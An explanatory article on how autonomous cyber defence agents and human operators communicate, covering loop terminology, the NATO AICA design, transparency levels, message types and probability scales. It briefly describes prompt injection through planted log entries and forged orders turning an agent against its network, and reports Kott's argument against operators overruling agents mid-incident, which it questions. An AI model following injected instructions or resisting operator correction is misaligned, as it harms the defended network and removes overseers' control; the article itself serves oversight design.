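# How autonomous cyber defence agents and human operators communicate, and how their interfaces support oversight

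## What autonomous cyber defence agents do and where people come in

An autonomous cyber defence agent is a program that monitors a computer network or a single device, judges whether it is under attack, and acts against the attacker with some independence from the people responsible for it. The action may be minor, such as fetching another log file, or drastic, such as cutting a server off from the network. Most older security tools detect trouble and report it. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, describes an autonomous agent as "a doer, not merely a watcher". It plans a response, carries it out and then helps the damaged system recover.

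Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, reviewed the literature, interviewed 23 experts and found no single definition of an autonomous cyber defence agent. The definitions differed over which tasks the agent performs, where in the network it may act, how far it may carry out its own decisions, and what people do while it runs. The last two differences concern the operators, the people who direct, supervise or rely on the agent. Operators and the agent can communicate their judgements and intentions only through an interface, using alerts, explanations, requests for approval, orders or a control that stops an action.

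### One alert from detection to recovery

Suppose that at two in the morning a laptop in a company's finance department starts sending data to a server it has never contacted. Security software on the laptop raises an alert, an automatic notice that some activity may be hostile. The alert goes to the company's security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors its systems and responds to attacks. At this step the alert has to include which machine was involved, when the activity happened and what the software detected. Software raises most alerts, but people also report suspicious activity. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey for the security training organisation SANS, found that alerts from laptops, servers and similar devices trigger a response at 86% of respondents' SOCs, and reports from users do so at 77%.

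The next step is triage, deciding whether the alert is harmless or needs further work. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent fourteen months inside a university's SOC and watched junior analysts do triage. The analysts gathered evidence from logs and security tools, judged whether the activity was benign or should go to a more senior colleague, and recorded the result in a ticket. They needed both formal procedures and local knowledge of the organisation's systems and users. An agent can gather much of the evidence by looking up the laptop's history, running a suspicious file in a sealed test environment and comparing the server's address with lists of known threats. It can also draft the report. But it may lack access to local information, such as the finance department's change of backup supplier on Friday. The agent should therefore give the analyst its evidence along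 with its verdict, and the analyst should tell the agent about the new supplier.

If the traffic is hostile, somebody has to contain the attack, for instance by isolating the laptop or disabling its user's account. A person weighs the threat against the interruption, since the laptop may be in the middle of the monthly payroll run. An agent can act almost at once. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) timed a research system over 100 trial runs, and the full response took roughly six seconds from the trigger. The decision took less than a tenth of a second, and most of the time went on writing up the incident in ordinary language. The agent must tell the person what action it proposes and the likely side effects, and the person must approve or refuse, unless someone has given permission in advance.

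Recovery means removing the attacker's software, restoring what it damaged and putting the laptop back into service. An agent can reinstall programs, restart processes and check whether its repairs worked. A person typically decides when the machine is fit to rejoin the network. Both that decision and any rollback (undoing an action that turns out to be a mistake) depend on an accurate record of everything the agent changed.

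### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe the person's role when the agent acts. With a human *in the loop*, the agent prepares to isolate the laptop and waits for an analyst's approval. With a human *on the loop*, the agent isolates the laptop immediately while an analyst watches and can stop or reverse the action. With the human *out of the loop*, the agent isolates the laptop without anyone watching, within limits people set beforehand, and the analyst reads about it later.

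*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a general framework for AI agents, spreads similar distinctions over five levels. At the lowest level, an agent performs a bounded task only when a person calls on it. At the middle level, it executes actions but stays "supervised, interruptible, and reversible", which is close to having a human on the loop. At the highest level, people delegate the authority to act. The framework describes the upper steps as a move from supervision at run time to governance in advance. The phrase "out of the loop" can therefore be misleading, because people who are absent when the agent acts have usually made earlier decisions that shape what it does.

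These phrases describe single actions better than whole agents. The same program may search logs without supervision but need an analyst's approval to delete an account. Lohn and colleagues suggest that autonomy could vary with the complexity of an action and the damage an error would cause.

### The operations centre and the military platform

A security operations centre (SOC) usually has good network connections, a staff and far too many alerts. Estimates of the number of alerts vary widely depending on who is asked. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners by the vendor Prophet Security, reports a median of about 100 a day and a mean close to 1,000, with some 28% never investigated. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, gives a figure of more than 3,000 a day and says nearly half go uninvestigated in many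 organisations. The agents that now work through these alerts mostly run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to log searches and other security tools.

The other setting is a vehicle, ship or drone in a war. In 2016 NATO set up a research group, IST-152, to design defensive agents for military networks, and the work ran until October 2019. Its main product was a design called AICA. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) sets out the design. The team knew of no agent yet built with all the capabilities they wanted.

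The design assumes a pessimistic scenario in which hostile software has entered one or more computers on the platform, or the crew suspects that it has. The platform cannot rely on a distant team of analysts because the enemy is jamming the radio or the crew must keep radio silence to avoid being found. The people on board, if there are any, have neither the skills nor the time to fight malware. The agent must therefore do most of the work itself. It must sense the state of the system, plan and choose a response, carry it out, learn from the result, and cooperate with other agents or with command and control (C2) when it can reach them. It may delete or quarantine software, but only on its own host computer and under rules of engagement. The design lets a remote controller observe and direct the agent, but the link is expected to fail often.

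An agent in a SOC can therefore normally ask an analyst, although this causes a delay, while an agent on the platform may have nobody to ask.

### From fixed rules to language models

The simplest automated defences follow rules. *COHORT* (2026) calls them scripted agents, which execute a predetermined sequence of actions without reasoning as they run. Many SOCs similarly use playbooks, which are written sequences of steps for a given kind of incident. Software can carry out some of the steps. A planning agent assembles its own sequence from a model of the network and a set of goals.

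In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which computers attacked one another and defended themselves without human help. According to Lohn and colleagues, the entrants used almost no machine learning and relied mostly on techniques that people had prescribed. Interest then moved to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts its behaviour over many attempts. Training an agent this way on a working network would be risky, so researchers built simulated ones. The Australian defence department's research arm released a simulator called CybORG in 2021, and the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions, used it.

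These simulations were small. The second CAGE challenge had thirteen computers and 158 possible defensive actions, of which the winning agent considered 36. Agents trained this way tended to fit their practice network too closely and struggle when it changed slightly. In June 2023, Lohn and colleagues concluded that no autonomous cyber defence system was in operational use.

Language models bring general knowledge to cyber defence and can read and write text. *COHORT* credits them with easing two weaknesses of reinforcement learning, its opacity and its poor transfer to new networks. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) proposes a language-model agent that handles an incident from end to end. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026), funded in part by DARPA and the US Military Academy, takes such models from planning to execution. These agents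 can help operators by explaining themselves in sentences, but a fluent explanation may be false. An attacker can also plant instructions in a log entry that the model then reads and follows, which is known as prompt injection.

### How much autonomy is in use in late 2026

Most SOCs use AI, but few let it act alone. In Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covered AI in security more broadly. Among organisations using it, 27% described their deployment as mature production and 7% as fully autonomous, meaning it ran with very little oversight. About two-thirds of practitioners said an AI tool had misled their team at least once in the previous year. Only 30% were confident in letting AI confirm a real threat without a person, and containment depends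 on that judgement.

Research supports autonomy less than the adoption figures might suggest. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) examined 87 core studies and found that nine used real SOC alert data or a working deployment. They conclude that the evidence does not yet justify fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. One of the nine studies followed 45 analysts who put 3,090 queries to the language model GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts used it mainly to interpret what they were seeing, and made the high-stakes decisions themselves.

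Vendors' figures need more caution because vendors sell the products. Even so, the figures suggest that human oversight remains common. In a survey by Darktrace, 14% of security professionals let AI take some remedial actions independently, while 70% required a person's approval first. Kohgadai reports that 44% let AI recommend actions for a person to execute, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, 13% extend this to medium-risk actions, and none allow full unsupervised autonomy. This last finding seems inconsistent with Bromiley's 7%, but the questions differed. Respondents characterised a deployment in one survey and said what they permit it to do in the other.

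The meaning of "production" also varies. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a vendor survey in which 39% of respondents used AI in full production. Dropzone AI, the vendor that ran the survey, also quotes the analyst firm Gartner, which puts stand-alone SOC agents at 1% to 5% market penetration and calls them "embryonic". The survey figure includes summarisers built into existing products, which the Gartner figure excludes. Some builders report large gains from individual deployments. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, for example, describes a system at a telecoms operator that, by its builders' own account, cut average detection and response times by 40%.

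### Speed against harm

The argument for letting agents act is that they are faster than people. Kohgadai cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that criminals take 29 minutes on average to spread from the first machine they compromise to others, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. In his own survey, an alert waits 55 minutes on average before an analyst picks it up, and a thorough investigation takes another 75. Those averages include trivial alerts, so the worst attacks may well get quicker attention, but no analyst can investigate anything in 27 seconds. Fast detection is not enough either. Defenders analysed the destructive program HermeticWiper within hours of its release by Russian attackers just before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but Lohn and colleagues note that it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later. They also point out that an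 agent loses its speed advantage if it must wait for approval at every step.

The case for waiting is that a wrong defensive action can cause harm. Isolating a server to stop an intruder also cuts off everyone who uses it, and wiping a computer may permanently destroy work. Kott acknowledges that an agent might "break" the machine it defends, and that its designers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

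The problem is worse when attacks are rare. In one large SOC whose measurements Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about 0.01% of daily alerts belonged to true attacks. For every 10,000 alerts, an agent that caught the one true attack and misjudged just 1% of the harmless alerts would flag about 101, of which 100 would be false. If it isolated a different machine for each, it would disconnect a hundred healthy machines to stop one attack, which would be justified only if the attack would do more harm than a hundred mistaken isolations. That condition is easier to meet when the action causes little disruption and is easy to undo than when it halts a hospital's records system.

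Kott argues that human intervention during an incident is unlikely to help, and he compares the operator of a cyber defence agent with the passenger of a self-driving car. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the passenger probably should not seize the wheel, because someone who has been driving less is likely to be less alert and less capable than the automatic system. Kott considers an operator who overrules the agent during an incident even less likely to improve matters, because cars were designed for human drivers, while the volume of data and the brevity of events in a network are poorly suited to the human mind.

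His conclusion still leaves people to choose the agent's goals, decision criteria and training examples, and to test its behaviour, before it goes into service. Once it is running, they can review what it did and change its goals and limits without taking it offline.

This argument is strong for the jammed vehicle but weaker for the SOC. Kott argues by analogy and reports no trial in which operators intervened and did worse. Kott also assumes that events are always too fast for operators, but Lohn and colleagues observe that large file transfers take time and that even automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection. An analyst may have hours to consider how to respond to an intruder who is quietly copying files, but no time to consider a program that is erasing disks. Goals and reviews improve the agent's conduct in the next incident, but they do little to help an operator who can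 see that the agent is shutting down the wrong server now.

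## Listing what the agent and the operator must tell each other

An operator who sees the agent shutting down the wrong server needs a way to intervene. In the NATO design for military platforms, Kott and colleagues require that a human controller, on board or at a distance, be able to observe, direct and modify the agent's actions "when a need arises and circumstances permit". The controller may also update the agent's software. Whenever asked, the agent must send data that help the controller judge whether the agent is still trustworthy.

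Observing, directing and modifying are too general to build a screen from, but the design works out one exchange in detail. An agent has a suspicious application running in a sealed test area and asks command and control (C2) whether to delete it. If the agent receives an authenticated reply, it checks that it can carry out the order, for instance that it has the right permissions, and answers "will do" or "cannot do" with a reason. It then plans the deletion, looking for other services that depend on the application. After carrying out the plan, it reports success or failure, with a reason for any failure. If C2 does not reply, the agent decides for itself.

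Even in this short dialogue, the controller learns separately that the agent can follow the order and that the order worked. The design also has the agent monitor whether it executed an action properly and, separately, whether the action changed the system as intended. The operator's screen should show both results. An agent may successfully block an address while the malware continues through another, and an operator who sees only "done" will think the incident is over.

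Kott and colleagues left much of the rest open. Their research problems include the interface and working protocols for collaborating with people, how people set an agent's goals, what trust between them should be based on, and how and why to overrule an agent's goals. Their roadmap puts human interaction in its third and last phase, after roughly five years of other work. That order is risky because a better interface can't explain an agent's actions later if the agent kept no record of why it chose them.

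### Starting from the operator's decisions

A designer can fill the gap by listing the decisions the operator has to make and working out what information each one requires, how much of it only the agent has, and when it must arrive. The same method applies to the agent's decisions, with the roles reversed.

Suppose the agent proposes to isolate the finance department's laptop. To allow or refuse this, the analyst needs to know which machine it is, what the evidence is, what isolation would interrupt, what may happen if she waits, and how to undo the action. The agent has most of this information, but the analyst may be the only one who knows that the payroll run finishes at six. The interface must therefore let her answer "not before six" as well as yes or no.

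An operator deciding whether to leave the agent in charge overnight needs different information: how often the agent has been wrong lately, whether its sensors are working, and whether anybody has changed its limits. A long account of one alert would not help much. Kott expects staff at a remote centre to use the agent's reports to judge its trustworthiness, measure its effectiveness and decide whether it needs an update.

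The right content also depends on who receives it. Kott and colleagues describe an attack in which malware passes from maintenance equipment into a vehicle and starts probing for the system that handles its battle information. The agent on board detects the probing and alerts the agents in the target systems, and C2 receives a notice that the vehicle may no longer be fully ready for operations. That notice helps a commander decide whether to send the vehicle out. A list of probed ports would be of little use to the commander, but the maintenance team will want it when they investigate how the malware got in.

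### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

The US Army Research Laboratory developed a framework for what an agent should show, called situation awareness-based agent transparency. Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) describes three levels of transparency. The agent shows its current plan at level 1, adds its reasoning at level 2, and adds the outcomes it predicts and how likely it judges them to be at level 3.

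For the laptop, level 1 might read "isolating the finance laptop now". The reasoning might be that the laptop is sending data to an unfamiliar server, and that blocking the server's address alone would fail because the malware has spare addresses. The prediction might be that the transfer will stop within seconds, the payroll run will fail, and the attacker has probably not reached another machine. (What "probably" should mean, and whether a number would be better, is a subject of its own.)

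Each level lets the analyst catch a different mistake. She can see from the plan that the agent has picked the wrong laptop. When she reads the reasoning, she can recognise the unfamiliar server as the new backup supplier's. The prediction lets her object even when the agent has every fact right, because she may prefer to let data leak for an hour rather than have payroll fail.

The laboratory tested the framework in simulations of perimeter defence, infantry support and convoy route planning. According to Barnes and colleagues, operators with more transparent agents were better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. Chen, Barnes and colleagues also report that operators consistently performed better as transparency increased and found transparent agents more trustworthy. Barnes and colleagues report that trust either rose or stayed the same. Operators did not reject an agent for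 revealing where its picture of the world was wrong, and they found it useful because they could see its limits.

Explanations can also lead people to trust an agent more than they should. In support of explanation, Barnes and colleagues cite a simulated reconnaissance mission in which people trusted robots that were sometimes wrong, as long as the robots explained their suggestions. This effect is also a risk with a language model, which can give a fluent but false reason, so its reasoning should link to evidence that the analyst can open and check.

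These experiments involved robots and vehicles, and each trial showed a single fixed moment that did not depend on the trial before. In a network, the attacker reacts to the agent's last move, so an explanation may be out of date after two minutes. At the least, each message needs a timestamp, and the agent needs to send a new message when its plan changes.

### Observable, predictable and directable

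Transparency covers what the agent shows but not what the operator can do about it. Designers of human-robot teams often apply a broader requirement, that each member be observable, predictable and directable. A member is observable if the others can see its state and whatever it knows that affects their work, predictable if they can anticipate its behaviour well enough to plan around it, and directable if they can change what it does. In 2016 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, listed poor observability, predictability, directability and auditability among the obstacles to trust in autonomous systems.

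To apply the requirement, a designer takes one task, lists how the agent and the people depend on each other, and checks each dependence against the three properties. For example, while the agent is isolating the laptop, an analyst may be copying its disk for evidence.

- *Observable:* The analyst must be able to see that the isolation has begun, and the agent must be able to see that somebody is copying the disk.
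- *Predictable:* If the agent always isolates a machine before wiping it, and always waits a fixed time in between, she knows how long she has.
- *Directable:* She should be able to tell the agent to cut the laptop's outgoing traffic but leave its connection to the payroll server.

An agent can have one of these properties without the others. A live feed of every command makes it observable, but that helps little if the analyst cannot stop it. The crew of the jammed vehicle can neither watch the agent closely nor direct it, so they must depend mostly on its being predictable. They can still rely on it if they know beforehand that it will never restart the engine controller while the vehicle is moving.

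### Messages in both directions

Barnes and colleagues describe a "privileged loop" in which the operator can change how much weight the agent gives its criteria, or change the plan itself. In their example, an agent sends a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule just as the task becomes urgent. The operator can give timeliness more weight and let the agent replan, or suggest sending a drone and have the agent work out the consequences.

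An analyst could handle the laptop in the same way. She could give more weight to keeping payroll running and let the agent look for a less disruptive way to contain the laptop, or she could suggest blocking a single address and ask what that would miss. Either is more useful than refusing the plan without explanation. After a refusal alone, the agent knows only that this plan is unacceptable, and it may propose another with the same fault.

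The laboratory's partners built such an exchange into IMPACT, a system for planning missions with several unmanned vehicles. The operator outlines a mission and sets priorities such as speed or choice of sensor. The software returns alternative plans and shows how well each one meets those priorities. In this way the operator conveys intent, which in military usage means the commander's overall objective rather than a fixed series of steps. Subordinates may abandon the plan if they find a better way to reach the objective, but an agent that has received only the steps cannot.

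People often manage with less explicit communication. A colleague who knows about the payroll run will mention it without being asked, because people can infer what others know and want, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Barnes and colleagues point out that agents lack this ability and have difficulty anticipating what a person will need to know. They therefore consider human teams an imperfect metaphor for people working with agents. The designer has to decide in advance what the agent should report unprompted (push) and what it should provide only when asked (pull).

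Agents are also poor at guessing what an instruction means. Barnes and colleagues warn that a robot told to put down a glass of water might not look for a table, as a person would. "Take the server offline" is at least as ambiguous, since it could mean disconnecting the server from the internet, disconnecting it from everything, or switching it off, which would lose the evidence in its memory. A restricted command language can remove some of the ambiguity, and the agent can restate an order in precise terms before doing anything hard to reverse.

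Both sides also need to know which of them is in charge. Some agents take over decisions when the operator is overloaded and hand them back afterwards. Kott wants a clear protocol for passing responsibility from the agent to the remote centre and back, and rules for periods when both are active. Without them, the agent might restore a connection that the centre has just cut.

### Why a robot's map does not suit a network

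A robot operator's map shows where the robot is, what is near it and how soon it could reach a given place, because distance on the screen represents distance on the ground. In a network, the relations that matter are instead topological (which machines can reach which), logical (which accounts may use which servers, and which programs depend on which) and temporal (the order of events).

When the agent proposes to isolate the finance laptop, the analyst needs to see which services would lose their connection, which other machines the attacker could already have reached, and what happened in which order. A floor plan showing where the laptop is would not help her much, because the laptop may have a direct connection to a server on another continent and none to the printer beside it. One administrator's account may also give an attacker a way into forty machines that never exchange traffic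 with one another. The order of events matters because a login that would probably be routine an hour before the malware arrived may be the attacker's if it happened an hour after.

### Sol, an early worked design

*Sol* (Bradshaw, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) describes an early framework that dealt with these relations, developed mainly at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition for network operations centres. Its Luna component runs software agents that take over much of the analysts' tedious, fast-moving work. Its KAoS component governs the agents through policies, enforceable rules about what they may or must do. For example, an organisation could let all agents label suspicious traffic but forbid them to block it. Operators can then direct many agents with one rule and partly predict each agent's behaviour without watching it.

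The third element is a set of displays on which agents and analysts work together. Sol applies coactive design, an approach that starts from how people and agents depend on each other. The aim is for analysts and agents to quickly reach a shared understanding of the situation, without either giving the other a finished answer.

The main display, the Flow Capacitor, has two horizontal planes, one above the other. Points on the upper plane represent the internet addresses that traffic comes from, and points on the lower plane represent the addresses it goes to. Each connection appears as a coloured dart falling from the upper plane to the lower one, with longer darts for connections that carry more data. Movable rings gather the darts by type of service, such as web traffic. The analyst can pause, rewind or slow the display, select a group of darts, and pass them to an agent for analysis or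 to a colleague. The analyst can also replace the address planes with a world map or with planes for categories such as economic sectors.

In one worked example, the display shows the sequence of events leading to an attack that floods power companies with traffic. A map of the attackers' locations would not show this sequence. Known hostile scanners in Italy receive signals from an unknown controller and probe machines on the US west coast. Some machines respond, and the scanners pass the responses to a controller in China. A group of hijacked computers then receives a burst of signals and attacks the power companies, joined by computers not yet listed as hostile.

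The designers borrowed many of their ideas from OZ, the institute's cockpit display. OZ replaces separate dials with a single picture and draws the aircraft's performance limits on it, so the pilot stays on course by lining up shapes. Bradshaw and colleagues report that, in repeated experiments, pilots made fewer errors and were less disoriented with OZ than with conventional instruments. Its advantage grew when the pilot was temporarily blinded by a flash or was reading something else.

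They could not carry over the performance limits. An aeroplane obeys fixed laws of aerodynamics, but a network changes constantly, and no one can define the limits it should stay within. They concluded that an analyst needs a tool for forming hypotheses and built a second display, the Observatory, to which the analyst adds a plane for each new question. In their example, an analyst investigates attacks on the control systems of power plants. She widens the search and finds attackers that the original report missed. Another plane shows that a second power company is also a target. The last plane shows where the plants are, so she knows to warn one local supervisor at the first company and several regional ones at the second. No designer could have predicted the order of her questions, which is a good reason to let operators query an agent as well as receive its reports.

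The evidence for Sol itself is thin. The OZ experiments tested pilots, and the attack scenarios illustrate what the displays can represent without measuring whether analysts find attacks sooner. Jones, O'Grady and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling and Integrating Cognitive Agents Within the Emerging Cyber Domain*, later used Sol for training software in which agents play attackers and defenders. They moved the agents from a simulated network to the Michigan Cyber Range, a practice network where the agents could use real hacking tools. The move was straightforward because Sol's tools and common definitions kept the agents separate from the details of either network, a result that is useful to engineers but does not test operators.

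### Does more transparency mean more work?

One objection is that operators already have too much to read. Kohgadai's survey found a mean of nearly 1,000 alerts a day, and reading a thirty-second explanation for each would take about eight hours. The crew of a vehicle under fire could spare even less attention.

The objection is sound against an agent that explains everything to everybody, but much weaker against one that has an explanation ready when an analyst wants it. Hiding the reasoning saves her work only if she never needs it or gives up checking. Otherwise, when she doubts a verdict, she has to investigate the alert herself. In the same survey, this takes 75 minutes on average, which is enough time to read 150 explanations.

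An agent can also cover all three levels of transparency briefly. Barnes and colleagues compare the IMPACT display, which sets out rival plans in detail for someone with time to choose, with one for a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad. The soldiers must react at once, so their display uses a simple picture and a few icons to show the robot's route, its main reason, the timing and the uncertainty. This simpler display still improved the soldiers' situational awareness and helped them trust the robot to the right degree.

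When an agent explains its actions matters as much as how much it explains. Barnes and colleagues, like Kott, think people should not override a driverless car in an emergency. They would leave emergency braking to the car and use the display to show the traffic and pedestrians ahead. By the same reasoning, a cyber defence agent should act within its limits and explain afterwards when a program is erasing disks, but can explain first when an intruder is slowly copying files. Experiments with frozen situations cannot establish how much explanation an operator can absorb during a long incident with several simultaneous attacks.

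A workable rule is for the agent to interrupt the operator when the operator has a decision to make or when something has not gone as the agent predicted, and to provide everything else on request. The table applies this rule to eight kinds of message. Messages from the operator need authentication, as in the NATO design, because an attacker who can forge an order or a change of goal can turn the agent against the network it defends.

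| Message | Content | Timing | Failure if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** (agent to operator) | Current task, health of sensors and links, who holds the decision | Always available; sent when something important changes | The operator mistakes a disabled agent for a quiet network |
| **Finding** (agent to operator) | What probably happened, the evidence, the uncertainty, what the agent could not check | When it could change a decision; revised when the evidence changes | The operator cannot tell a sound warning from a false one |
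| **Intention** (agent to operator) | Planned action, reason, expected effects and side effects, how to undo it | Before the action if time allows, otherwise straight after | The operator first hears of the action from the users it has cut off |
| **Request** (agent to operator) | The approval or fact the agent needs, the options, the deadline, what it will do if nobody answers | Early enough for a person to think and reply | The agent stalls, or acts without a fact the operator could have supplied |
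| **Limit reached** (agent to operator) | The missing permission, skill or resource, or the action that failed; what remains undone | At once | Each side assumes that the other is dealing with the attack |
| **Order** (operator to agent) | Action, target, extent, duration | At any time; the agent replies "will do" or "cannot do" at once and reports the result later | The agent continues with a plan that the operator wanted to stop |
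| **Correction** (operator to agent) | The mistaken fact or judgement, the right one, which cases it covers | When the operator notices the error; the agent confirms what it has changed | The agent repeats the mistake on the next similar alert |
| **Change of goal** (operator to agent) | New objective, priorities, what to protect, when the change expires | Before an incident where possible; during one if circumstances change | The agent sacrifices other services to protect a payroll run that has already finished |

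## Choosing words and numbers for the agent's judgement

When an agent reports that "this host is probably compromised", the analyst has to guess what it means. "Compromised" could mean that malware once ran on the host or that an intruder controls it now, and "probably" could mean 55% or 90%. She also can't tell whether the agent examined the whole disk or read one line of a log.

A judgement she can use has four parts:

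- *The claim*, worded precisely enough that somebody can later decide whether it was true.
- *The likelihood*, or how probable the agent judges the claim to be.
- *The analytic confidence*, or how good the evidence behind that judgement is.
- *The reliability of the sources*, meaning the track record of the sensors, logs and threat lists that supplied the evidence.

For the laptop, the agent might write: "It is likely (55–80%) that an intruder has had control of the finance laptop since 01:50. Analytic confidence is low, because the only evidence is one outgoing connection and an entry on a threat list. The laptop's own sensor is usually reliable, but the list has often included harmless servers." The analyst can then question the likelihood, the confidence and the reliability of each source separately.

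### Likelihood and analytic confidence

An agent might give two alerts the same 70% likelihood of an attack. For the first, it has examined the machine's disk, memory and traffic, but the one record that would have shown whether there was an attack was lost when the machine restarted. For the second, it has a single log entry of a kind that has meant an attack seven times out of ten. A phone call could change the second figure to 5% or 95%, but nothing the agent can still collect will change the first much. The analyst should therefore call before isolating the second machine, but gains little by waiting to act on the first.

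The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes analytic confidence in similar terms, as how sound and stable the basis for a likelihood is. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also explain the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. For the second alert, an agent might write "low; would rise if the finance department does not recognise this server".

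The two ratings are separate but not independent. In an example from the US National Intelligence University (NIU), an analyst can sensibly judge, with moderate confidence, that the imaginary country Sylvania will probably invade its rival Freedonia. It makes no sense to judge with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because weak evidence cannot support near certainty. An interface could flag low confidence paired with near certainty in an agent's report as a likely fault.

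Readers also confuse confidence and likelihood ratings when they appear together. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. According to NIU, the rule did not end the confusion, because agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels meant. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. If an agent rates nearly everything "moderate", the rating is useless to the analyst, who has to rely on the reason that follows it.

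### Estimative words

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that approved the warning. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964), he recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the same wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

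Kent's remedy was a short list of expressions with fixed odds. His first list had eleven, but he decided that intelligence was too inexact to support such fine distinctions and that readers could not have told them apart from the words alone. He started again from the numbers and settled on five grades between impossibility and certainty. The current American and British scales each have seven.

The table compares them. Its last column comes from OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025). OASIS maintains STIX, the standard format in which security tools exchange threat information. STIX scores run from 0 to 100, and the standard converts them into words under the heading "DNI Scale (ICD203)".

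| Term | Kent | ODNI (ICD 203) | UK government (approximate) | OASIS (STIX score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Almost certain** | 93%, give or take 6 | 95–99% | 95% to under 100% | 90–100 |
| **Very likely, highly likely** | Same as "almost certain" | 80–95% | 80–90% | 80–89 |
| **Likely, probable** | 75%, give or take 12 | 55–80% | 55–75% | 60–79 |
| **About even** | 50%, give or take 10 | 45–55% | "Realistic possibility", 40% to under 50% | 40–59 |
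| **Unlikely** | 30%, give or take 10 | 20–45% | 25–35% | 20–39 |
| **Very unlikely, highly unlikely** | No separate grade | 5–20% | 10–20% | 10–19 |
| **Remote, almost no chance** | 7%, give or take 5 ("almost certainly not") | 1–5% | Above 0% to 5% | 0–9 |

A developer who programs an agent to use one of these scales will face problems that a human author can ignore. On the ICD 203 scale, exactly 80% is both "likely" and "very likely". The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges and has no term for 50%. The STIX ranges also differ from the ICD 203 ranges they are supposed to represent. A 58% likelihood is "likely" under ICD 203, but a STIX score of 58 becomes the weaker "roughly even chance". A 92% likelihood is "very likely" under ICD 203, but a STIX score of 92 becomes the stronger "almost certain".

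Some words mislead even readers who know the scale. Kent points out that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, yet "improbable" sounds like a reason to stop worrying. An analyst who reads that an intruder is "unlikely" to control the server that holds every password may close the alert, although she would not ignore a 30% chance of it. The agent should show the number prominently for such claims.

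### The Admiralty code

NATO members use the Admiralty code to grade intelligence reports, with a letter for the reliability of the source and a separate digit for the credibility of the information.

| Source | | Information | |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Completely reliable | **1** | Confirmed by other sources |
| **B** | Usually reliable | **2** | Probably true |
| **C** | Fairly reliable | **3** | Possibly true |
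| **D** | Not usually reliable | **4** | Doubtful |
| **E** | Unreliable | **5** | Improbable |
| **F** | Reliability cannot be judged | **6** | Truth cannot be judged |

A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true, but no other source has confirmed it. An agent can grade reports from machines in the same way. The laptop's sensor might get a B for its record over the past year, and a threat list that often names harmless servers might get a D. The agent needs a second, independent source before it can grade a report 1, or confirmed. Two threat lists that copied the same entry from a third count as one source.

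The digits do not form a consistent scale of probability. A 2 indicates only a likelihood, but a 1 also means that other sources agree. Kent also objected to 3, because "possibly true" sits in the middle of the scale as though it meant even odds. He wanted to keep "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate.

### How 72 becomes "confirmed"

A STIX object can have a confidence property, a whole number from 0 to 100 that represents its creator's confidence that the data are correct. OASIS provides conversion tables for several other scales and requires tools to use them when they display the number in one of those scales. Suppose an agent scores its finding about the laptop at 72:

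1. The first tool displays confidence as none, low, medium or high. Scores from 70 to 100 count as "High", so the analyst sees "High".
2. She copies the finding into a second tool and selects "High". The table converts "High" to 85.
3. A third tool displays the Admiralty code. Scores from 80 to 100 become a 1, "confirmed by other sources".

Each step follows the standard, but nobody has confirmed anything. If the third tool had received the original 72, it would have shown a 2, "probably true". If the organisation lets its agent isolate machines at a score of 80 or more, the conversions would also have given the agent permission to do so.

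Copying labels is only part of the problem. If an agent scores a finding at 80 on the strength of a single sensor, the tables convert that score directly to "confirmed by other sources". They convert "Low" to 15, which becomes "improbable" on the Admiralty scale and "highly unlikely" on a scale of estimative words. An analyst who chose "Low" because she had little evidence of an intrusion would then appear to have evidence against one.

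Members of the committee that drafted the standard anticipated this problem. Terry MacDonald had objected to a 0 to 100 scale, and Keirstead (2016), in *MISP Taxonomies*, answered that a common number would avoid locking STIX into one scale. Each vendor or group could show its users any scale it liked, and the tools would remain interoperable because they would compare the underlying numbers. On 13 September 2016, John Wunder of the research organisation MITRE described a "high" from one tool turning into an Admiralty 1 in another, and asked, "But was it actually confirmed by other sources?" Keirstead replied that machines would assign many of the scores. He argued that a product that draws a conclusion from a hundred pieces of data has to compute its confidence from theirs, which it cannot do with the Admiralty code.

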